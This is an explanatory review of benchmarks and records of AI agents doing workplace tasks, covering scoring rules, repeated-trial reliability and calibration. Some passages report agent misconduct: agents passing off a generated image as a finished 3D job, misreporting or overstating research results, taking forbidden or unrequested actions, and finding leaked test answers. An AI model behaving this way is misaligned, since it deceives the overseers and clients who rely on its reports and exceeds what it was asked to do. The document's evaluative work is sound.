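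*SWE-Clar* (2026) found a similar pattern with nine models on software jobs taken from the freelancing site Upwork. When requests were incomplete, agents did better if they could ask the client questions, but still not as well as with complete requests. Sometimes an agent's answer about a requirement didn't match its code.

Even when all the information is written down, the agent has to find it. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. Two experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, then picked the files needed for each, as the makers of most benchmarks do. They chose a median of nine files per task. The employee doing the real job could see hundreds, and in two of the positions, 775.

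Three agents did every task both with only the files experts had selected and with all the employee's files. They met 76.7% of the criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with all of them. Almost all of the drop came from agents not finding the evidence they needed. They read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria with the selected files, but for only 72.8% with all the files. When they did find it, they succeeded about equally often (82.7% with the selected files and 84.2% with all of them). Eight tasks are too few to estimate the 8.7-point drop precisely (the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points), but its direction suggests that tests with selected files overstate how well an agent will do at a company that just gives it access to the shared drive.

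An always-on assistant also has to notice when there is work to do. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) hid 120 tasks in the email, chats, calendars and files of a simulated company. An agent read one employee's records, listed the work that person had to do, and then did each task in a new session. Across 17 models, average scores ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5, where 1 means the agent found and completed every task.

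The weakest models mainly failed to find the work, with Haiku missing about half of the tasks. Stronger models found nearly all of the tasks and failed while carrying them out, most often when they had to change the right records in a business system and no others. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, the most of any model, but came seventh overall because in 41% of its attempts it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was stuck.

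Chen and colleagues count asking a question as a failure because nobody answers. In supervised use, someone might take a minute to reply, and the question might prevent an expensive mistake. In one common case, an agent saw two requests from the same day about the same account, mistook these separate tasks for conflicting rules, and asked which to follow. A manager might well prefer that question to a guess.

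The score is too lenient on false tasks. Agents raised 1,663 of them across all runs, and 60% were requests that someone had already dealt with. Grok 4.7 reopened 68 such requests per run and still came fourth, because the agents only carried out tasks that matched a real one. In the shop, reopening a closed ticket could mean paying the refund again.

### A card game and a desktop

Agents can succeed at some tasks that require long chains of decisions. In the card game Slay the Spire, a player fights up a tower with a deck that grows along the way. A weak card taken early keeps turning up in later fights, and a single defeat ends the game. The research group Epoch AI found that language models reached a win rate of over 90% within six months. The cards and opponents differ each game, so a model can't win by memorising a sequence of moves.

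Early choices matter in both Slay the Spire and CEO-Bench, but Slay the Spire prints its rules on the cards and shows the damage within a turn or two. Models can also learn from the many strategy discussions its players have written. The contrast suggests that hidden information and slow feedback are harder for agents than many dependent decisions, though the two tests used different models and harnesses.

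Operating a computer through its screen is harder still. The best score on the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6% in June 2026. Much higher figures were circulating by August, but they show progress only if the scoring rule was the same. An agent that correctly fills in nine of ten fields on a form gets most of the credit under one rule and none under another.

### When one mistake fails the task

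Two accurate scores from the same test can differ greatly depending on the scoring rule. In Meng, Du and colleagues' *ClawMark*, which tests agents as coworkers over several simulated days, the best score with partial credit was 75.8 out of 100, but the best rate of full completion was 20.0%.

Scoring only full completion exaggerates small differences between agents because the chances of success on each duty multiply, as they do over the steps of a task. Suppose a simulated workday has 30 independent duties. An agent that gets 98.8% of them right will have a perfect day 70% of the time, while one that gets 94.8% right will have one only 20% of the time. Some of the gap between Fable 5.2 and the 13 weakest models in ORGWorld may therefore come from a modest difference on each duty.

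Someone who reviews the agent's work would hardly notice those four percentage points. If nobody reviews it, those points are the difference between a mistake about once in three days and a mistake on most days. Partial credit is therefore the better guide to supervised use, provided that the reviewer can find the faulty parts with little effort, while full completion is better for judging unattended use, where nobody finishes what the agent left undone.

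But full completion doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does. A late spreadsheet counts the same as a leaked salary, while the shop cares about the loss L from each error as well as the number of errors. A company could learn more from a test that reported harmful actions separately from unfinished work. CoworkerBench comes close to this by checking technical work separately from how the agent deals with people, and its results are not reassuring. On tasks with both kinds of check, the agent passed every technical check in 79.0% of the failed runs by the three strongest configurations, and failed only in how it dealt with people.

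### Simulated colleagues and real professionals

All of these figures depend on how well the simulated people behave. Scripted lines are the same in every run, but a simulated colleague limited to them can't respond to an unexpected question. A language model playing the colleague can respond to anything, but it may be more patient and cooperative than a busy sales manager. Equations, as in CEO-Bench, give predictable results that flattery is unlikely to change, but real customers don't only compare price with quality. They also lie, misunderstand the policy and send the wrong photograph. Real shops run by agents have real customers, but nobody can rerun the same month with a different model.

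Barres et al. checked their simulated colleagues more thoroughly than most. They discarded runs in which scripted events did not happen as written, and found that in 2.9% of graded runs a colleague broke its instructions in a way that could affect the result. They also had three different models play the colleagues on 30 tasks, and found no significant change in the agents' scores. This makes it less likely that the results depend on which model plays the colleagues. It doesn't show that human colleagues would behave the same way, since all three models might be too agreeable.

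Scores also depend on who builds the simulation. In WorkWorlds, replacing one expert's selection of files with the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the best and worst of the three agents.

ORGWorld's 69.6% does not by itself show how far agents fall short of employees, because an employee might also forget something on three days in ten. Barres and colleagues compared their benchmark, CoworkerBench, with nine similar ones and found that only theirs reported how people score in the agent's place. Professionals working alone met 39.6% of its checks and passed 6.2% of the workdays.

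The professionals had a much harder job than the agents because they were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. An experienced employee working at normal speed would surely score higher. Even so, the comparison shows that agents are relatively weak on discretion and fairness. The average agent beat the professionals, some of whom had help from an AI assistant, by 26 percentage points on technical checks but by only one point on discretion and fairness, a lead that could easily be chance.

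CoworkerBench also selects for difficult tasks. Barres and colleagues generated 3,354 tasks and kept 100, each of which at least one of four leading models had failed at least once. The failure rate on an average day at a company could therefore be considerably lower than on the benchmark.

Such tests also go out of date quickly. In Xu's *TheAgentCompany*, an early simulated software company, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks and could not complete the longer ones. The best models in YC-Bench are several releases old, so the bankruptcies it reports are weak evidence about an agent a company would use today. ORGWorld and CoworkerBench deserve more weight because they include the newest models.

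Agents' discretion may improve more slowly than their other abilities. Barres and colleagues compared the scores of 15 models with a general index of AI capability. On most checks, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.87. On keeping confidences, the correlation was only 0.30, and even the three strongest configurations failed 31.4% of the checks. There were only 36 of these checks, and human reviewers and the AI grader agreed on them less than on any others. Still, a more capable model may not be more discreet, which matters to a company that gives its agent access to salaries or medical records.

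## Repeated trials of the same task

A shop owner who has watched an agent handle a refund correctly wants to know whether it will do so again. She can't tell from an average success rate of 50%, because the agent might have an even chance on every refund, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest.

To separate these cases, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k ("pass hat k") in *τ-bench*. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits jobs like programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep one that works, but not refunds, because a correct payment on the second try doesn't undo a wrong one on the first.

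If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Simply cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, and with so few runs this shortcut gives too high an answer on average.

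### Two agents that average 50%

Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of success on every task. A second agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance of success on the rest.

| | Even chance on every task | Always, never and even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in four runs (pass@4) | 94% | 65% |
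| Success in all four runs (pass^4) | 6% | 35% |
| Chance of success after one success on the same task | 50% | 83% |
| Chance of success after four successes on the same task | 50% | 97% |

The first agent scores higher on pass@4, but the second is far more useful to the shop. The owner could try each kind of refund four times in a test system, give the agent the kinds it got right every time, and send the others to a clerk. With the first agent, four successes would be luck. METR found that GPT-5 resembled the second agent on tasks near its time horizon.

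### From τ-bench to its successors

τ-bench simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for changing the company's records. A program compares the final records with the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. The customer's instructions stay the same in every run, but her wording varies. The scoring is slightly lenient, since an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still pass.

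In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of the same task, was about 25%. Sierra, the company behind the tests, reports in its post *τ-knowledge* that frontier models now routinely exceed 80% on the older ones.

In τ-Banking, a harder successor, the agent must find the bank's rules itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents roughly 700 linked documents to search. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of runs and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later succeeded in 37.4% of runs and had a pass^4 of 20.6%, though Sierra had also changed the search tools.

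Two other tests also ran each task three times. Barres and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra solved half of CoworkerBench's simulated workdays in all three attempts and 84.0% at least once. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested coding agents on 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once, so it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs.

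The table compares these results with the lowest pass^k possible for each average, which occurs when the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

| Test | Agent | Average | Runs (k) | pass^k | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 4 | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 4 | 20.6% | 2% |
| CoworkerBench | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 3 | 50.0% | 32% |
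| Rails coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 3 | 86% or 90% | 78% |

In every case the agent repeated its successes much more often than the average alone would guarantee. Dividing pass^4 by the average gives the chance that an agent that solves a task once will also solve it in all three of the next runs. For τ-Banking, this chance rose from 36% with GPT-5.2 to 55% with GPT-5.5. That is real progress, but after GPT-5.5 handles a case correctly, there is still a 45% chance that it will fail at least once in three more attempts.

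The newest scores, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, don't include pass^k. Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with an average of 51.3%, about twice the best average in March, but its pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench* results, some models with lower averages were much more consistent across repeated trials than models with higher averages.

An inconsistent agent may also do harm in the runs that fail. Astra solved 32 CoworkerBench tasks in some runs but not others, and in 16 of those tasks it did something forbidden in at least one failing run. On τ-Banking, many models did everything the customer needed but also did something she hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card.

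### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

An agent can also be unreliable because it fails when a customer rephrases a request, or because it makes rare but expensive mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and cost similar amounts. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04.
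- Robustness: how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data arrive in a different format or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are, as judged by a language model.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

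Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but some lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. So an agent might recover when the refund tool times out but mishandle a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Newer models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

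The final version of the study corrects the preprint from early 2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original formula gave a task zero for consistency unless all five runs agreed, so four successes in five scored the same as a near-even split. The preprint's consistency scores, which ran from 30% to 75%, were too low as a result, and the corrected overall scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or on websites hosting copies of the test, and blocked access to both. They added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. Accuracy jumped again, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

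### Objections to the measures

One objection is that reliability needs no separate attention, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy. Below that, two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency as much as the two in the example above. Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming assistant should give different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest that users leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose.

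In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reject the objection that an agent with 99% accuracy would be good enough even if its failures were unpredictable. They think high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. That seems right for an agent that can delete customer records, but it is too strict for one that issues $60 refunds, where a few unpredictable errors may cost less than checking every payment.

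They also concede that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress isn't necessarily slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% reliability will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The size of the gap also depends on how improvement is measured. In the tracker, the lowest-ranked agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Accuracy rises much more in absolute terms, but the gains are much closer when measured by the distance to a perfect score, which shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and even the weakest agents score at least 0.84 on it, so that part had little room to improve.

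The measures aren't fully independent of accuracy, either. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and the lowest-ranked agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. This may help explain why the study found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones. pass^k avoids the problem because it counts only repeated success.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

If an agent could tell which of its runs had failed, the shop would need to check only those. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then tested the ratings for calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, in about 80% of the runs it rates at 80%. An agent discriminates well if it gives successful runs higher ratings than failed ones. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated,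 but its ratings don't help a clerk decide which refunds to check.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. The study measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The 15 agents in the tracker have discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent (80.0%) has the lowest score.

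Suppose that 20% of the shop's runs fail and a clerk checks the 30% with the lowest confidence. If the ratings of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the clerk would check about 58% of the failures for an agent with a score of 0.75 and 34% for one with a score of 0.54, compared with 30% if the runs were chosen at random. Even with the best of these agents, the clerk would leave about two-fifths of the failures unchecked.

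Having a second model review the agent's work may not help much if both misunderstand the task in the same way. Barres and colleagues examined failed checks in runs that AI reviewers had approved without seeing the list of checks. In 47% of cases the reviewer never mentioned the mistake, in 39% it described what the agent had done and judged it correct, and in only 14% it recognised the problem but approved the run anyway. More careful reading might catch the mistakes reviewers overlooked, but not those they judged correct.

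Another way to find doubtful cases is to run the same task several times in a test system and compare the results. If the agent refunds $60 in one run and $120 in another, at least one run must be wrong. But this can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time, which is easy to find only if someone has the right answer.

### Few repeats of fixed tasks

Three to five runs can separate tasks that an agent usually completes from those it usually fails, but they can't show that it almost never fails. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 successes in a row. Kryukov and Petrov paid $75 for Fable 5.1's 63 runs. At that price, 299 runs of a single task would cost about $356. The shop could instead run 299 different refunds, which would put an upper limit on the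 average failure rate but might miss one kind of refund that always goes wrong.

Faulty tasks distort the results too. The reliability study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had errors. Some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, according to *Benchmark*, a Princeton page about the reduced set. An agent that correctly refuses will fail such a task every time and look overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved calibration, but didn't reliably improve consistency or robustness.

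The study also used one harness for each benchmark and, where possible, turned off the randomness in how models normally choose words. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

Repeated trials keep the tasks fixed, but a real shop changes its policy, adds products and updates its software. Any of these changes could make the agent always fail at a kind of refund it used to always get right. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend varying the tasks and testing again at regular intervals. For bounded work, the shop can test the agent on a set of typical refunds whenever it changes the policy or the model. A request like "Cut our refund costs without annoying good customers" may come only once, and even a simulated company restarted from the beginning can end one run with half the money it makes in another.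 Without repeats, the shop can't find out in advance whether its agent reliably completes such a project.

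## Real professional tasks

Other tests use work that people already do for pay, and most apply a client's or employer's standards to the agent's version. Experts have to inspect many of the results, which is expensive, so agents usually get only one attempt at each task. These tests therefore provide little evidence about consistency, but they come closest to measuring whether a company could use what the agent produced.

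### A research group tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI, the group behind the Slay the Spire results, tried to automate some of its own jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each agent had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

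In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff scored the models' work against the requirements they would set for a colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on language models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities.

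Many researchers have set a limit too low. The second mistake is worse, because the agent didn't connect the strange result with a limit it had chosen itself. That is a failure of both coherence and repair. Fable 5.1 failed differently when it had to design a chart. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. An editor would notice this failure of taste at a glance, but to catch the faulty experiment, a supervisor would have to ask why a fifth of the runs were empty.

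The agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including these two newer ones, met the employee standard. This result depends partly on how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once agents can do them, the remaining tasks will always make agents look unready. The November result shows that agents still can't do some of Epoch's work, but it doesn't show how much.

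### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork. In one, a client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute cartoon advertisement to go with a recorded voice-over. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, although half took under 11.5 hours and half cost under $200.

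Reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three reviewers vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports that they agreed 94.4% of the time. But agents failed nearly every project when the index began, and two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The reported agreement therefore doesn't show that reviewers agree on borderline work, which is becoming more common as agents improve.

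In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. In June 2026, a Scale AI researcher said the best rate was still below 5% (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*). Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July. By late October, the Scale Labs leaderboard had Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The top two are effectively tied, since they differ by only one project (51 and 50 out of 240).

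Better harnesses may account for some of this progress. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with a longer time limit and better software, so neither change can explain most of the rise.

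At a 15.8% acceptance rate, an agent isn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project in the July tests. If it spent the full amount each time, each accepted project would cost about $950, not counting the cost of paying someone to pick out the good ones. A client could pay much less per accepted project by delegating only the kinds of project that agents usually get right. Early successes were concentrated in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

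### Why the freelance work fails

When the index launched, reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, unusable or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A project could have more than one fault. The inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changes from one view to the next, are clearly failures of coherence. Some of the incomplete work may be too, since an agent that forgets to include a file has lost track of a requirement. But an agent that delivers a truncated video may just have had trouble with the editing software. Most of the other faults seem to come from a lack of skill, taste or suitable tools.

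These figures describe agents from 2025, but newer agents' work has similar faults. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but a close look showed crudely rounded prongs around the stone. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it instead used an image generator to make an attractive picture, which would convince a client who opened nothing else that the job was done.

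An AI reviewer might make the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens and inspects files, and adjusted it until it matched human judgements of earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Catching the fake bathroom requires opening and examining the 3D model, which takes some of the same software skills the worker lacked, so the repair premise is weakest where the agent most needs help.

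Agents' success rates on the index didn't fall as projects took people longer, whereas they did on METR's software tasks. If agents failed mainly because they lost track during long projects, they should have failed most often on the longest ones. This is some evidence that coherence isn't the main obstacle in freelance work, though human hours may be a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. For example, current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

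### Office work

Agents look much better on OpenAI's GDPval. Brand and Burnham describe 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list while following international standards. Other experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

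By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. The total of 74% measures how often its work was judged at least as good as the work it was compared with, though it is often taken as the share of work the model can do. An agent's quote can lose to a slightly better one even if the customer would have been happy with it, and a quote with a wrong price can still win if the other quote also has one.

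The newer results come from a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which compares models with each other and leaves out the professionals. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter item, reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, over 100 points more than Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, which also ranks chess players, a lead of D points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

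or 64% for 100 points. Opus 5 is therefore clearly better than Fable 5 at these tasks. But without human work in the comparison, the rating can't show how often a client would prefer either model to a professional.

APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take experts about two hours, and the agent has to find what it needs among files from unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 75.5%, but the test has been revised since then, so the increase may not all be progress.

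### When a program does the grading

Agents' Last Exam, released in June 2026, has 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Code scores the results, so they don't depend on a reviewer's taste or a language model's leniency. At launch, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the highest pass rate, 24.0%, and Fable 5 came third with 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Most combinations of model and harness completed none of the hardest tasks. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current agents probably do better.

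With partial credit, GPT-5.5 scored 42.8% in Codex and 45.8% in another harness, Ale Claw, but its pass rate was lower in Ale Claw, at 23.0%. Both differences are small, but a company that plans to finish the work itself might prefer Ale Claw, and one that wants finished work might prefer Codex.

Automated tests can only check what their writers thought to test. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on Scale Labs' October leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro V2, which uses such tests to grade long tasks from public programming projects. METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review changes that agents had written. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

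The agents in METR's study date from 2025 or earlier, so the share of changes rejected may be lower now. Maintainers normally explain what they dislike about a change and the programmer tries again, but these agents had no chance to revise their code after review. A rejected change that works but needs tidying may still save a lot of time when a person supervises the agent. The result is more worrying for unattended use, because a company that relied on the tests would have merged all of these changes. Over hundreds of changes, badly organised code could make further changes harder for both people and agents.

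### Research questions without a known answer

Research is a harder test of open-ended work, because the agent has to decide what to try and when the evidence is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't recall them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

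Those researchers knew the problems best, though they may have favoured their own approach. Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. But the contrast between the engineering and the conclusions fits Epoch's pilot experiment, in which GPT-6 Astra ran the models but misinterpreted the results.

Epoch AI measured the shortfall in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The score is the share of the human method's gain that the agent's method achieves. For example, if the human method raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, an agent whose method raised it to 51.5% would score 15%. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15% and Fable 5 scored 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

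Most human researchers given the same assignment would probably fall short of 100% too, because researchers try many ideas and Epoch chose one that had worked. A fairer comparison would give several people the same question, budget and computers.

The agents also overstated their results in their reports, which is harder to excuse. A manager who leaves an agent to do research may see little besides its report. If the agent admits that it achieved almost nothing, she loses the money spent on the experiments. If it claims success, she may build the next project on a method that barely works. Unattended research would be much less risky if agents reported failure honestly, even if they got no better at research.

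### Why the scores differ so much

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has a test of 50 professional tax assignments spread over 1,789 files. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. It also leads APEX-Agents, with 75.5%. Tax work may be harder for it than banking or law, but the difference in scores also depends on how each test defines success. The table compares the main tests and gives the best reported result for each.

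| Test | Tasks | What counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Written by experts, with irrelevant files | Facts in a rubric | 75.5% |
| GDPval | Written by experts, with only the necessary files | Win or tie against a professional | 74% |
| Epoch's study | Epoch's own work | Share of requirements met | 65% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Work from 55 occupations | Passing checks by code | 24.0% |
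| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects | A client would accept the work | 21.25% |
| Surge AI's tax test | Professional tax assignments | At least 95% of a rubric | 10.8% |

Scoring rules alone can produce gaps this large. Suppose a tax assignment has 20 independent requirements and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each. It would score 82% under Epoch's rule but pass only about 10% of attempts under Surge AI's, which allows at most one missed requirement.

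The choice of tasks matters just as much. The Remote Labor Index favours projects whose results reviewers can check by looking or listening, such as animation and product design, while GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, at which language models are much better. Some benchmarks are also deliberately difficult. Experts used language models to make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 specialist fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, in which the best model scores 12%. None of these percentages estimates the share of an ordinary job that an agent could take over.

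Benchmarks also differ widely in how much background they give agents. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply little beyond the necessary information, which is fairly realistic for a freelancer but much less so for an employee. Brand and Burnham note that even APEX-Agents, with its cluttered folders, leaves out the company's wider policies and strategy. They conclude that agents with perfect scores on such tests would change how people work, with more delegating and checking, but would not necessarily be able to replace whole professions.

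Finally, most of these tests give the agent one set of instructions and judge the result. The tree-care company would normally see a draft, ask for a friendlier voice or a greener logo, and get another version. Its freelancer could also ask questions before starting. An agent that fails after one attempt might succeed after two rounds of comments, so these scores probably understate what agents can do under supervision. But giving comments takes time. The Scale AI researcher Udari Madhushani Sehwag told Dunham that an agent might cut a 30-minute task to 10 minutes when a person reviews the work. Those numbers were an illustration, and the saving disappears if finding and fixing the agent's mistakes takes more than 20 minutes.

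## Records and surveys of agents in use

Agents that fail most professional tests are still useful to many users because users can choose which tasks to hand over, correct the agent halfway and discard bad work. Companies' records and surveys show how people do this and how often they have to step in. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed collecting more such data because benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated.

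### Agents at work inside AI companies

The most detailed records come from AI companies. Their employees get the newest models first, know them well and don't pay for them, so they probably get more out of agents than most users do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

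In a September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, OpenAI said that an AI classifier decided whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. If the November figures also leave them out, and 30% of tasks had uncertain outcomes, the true success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. An AI judge may also approve mistakes that a person would catch, as the AI reviewers in CoworkerBench often did.

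Agents' success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models for users. Watching a training run is largely classification, since the agent reads logs and decides whether something has gone wrong. Inference code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

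With differences this large, the average success rate depends heavily on what researchers delegate. If half of the tasks were checks on training runs and half were inference code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If three-quarters were checks, the same agents would succeed about 66% of the time. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

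Agents also succeed much more often with help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean a total success rate of over 70%, counting tasks where a researcher intervened. An agent could therefore be a good assistant for a day's work even if it fails too often to do that work alone.

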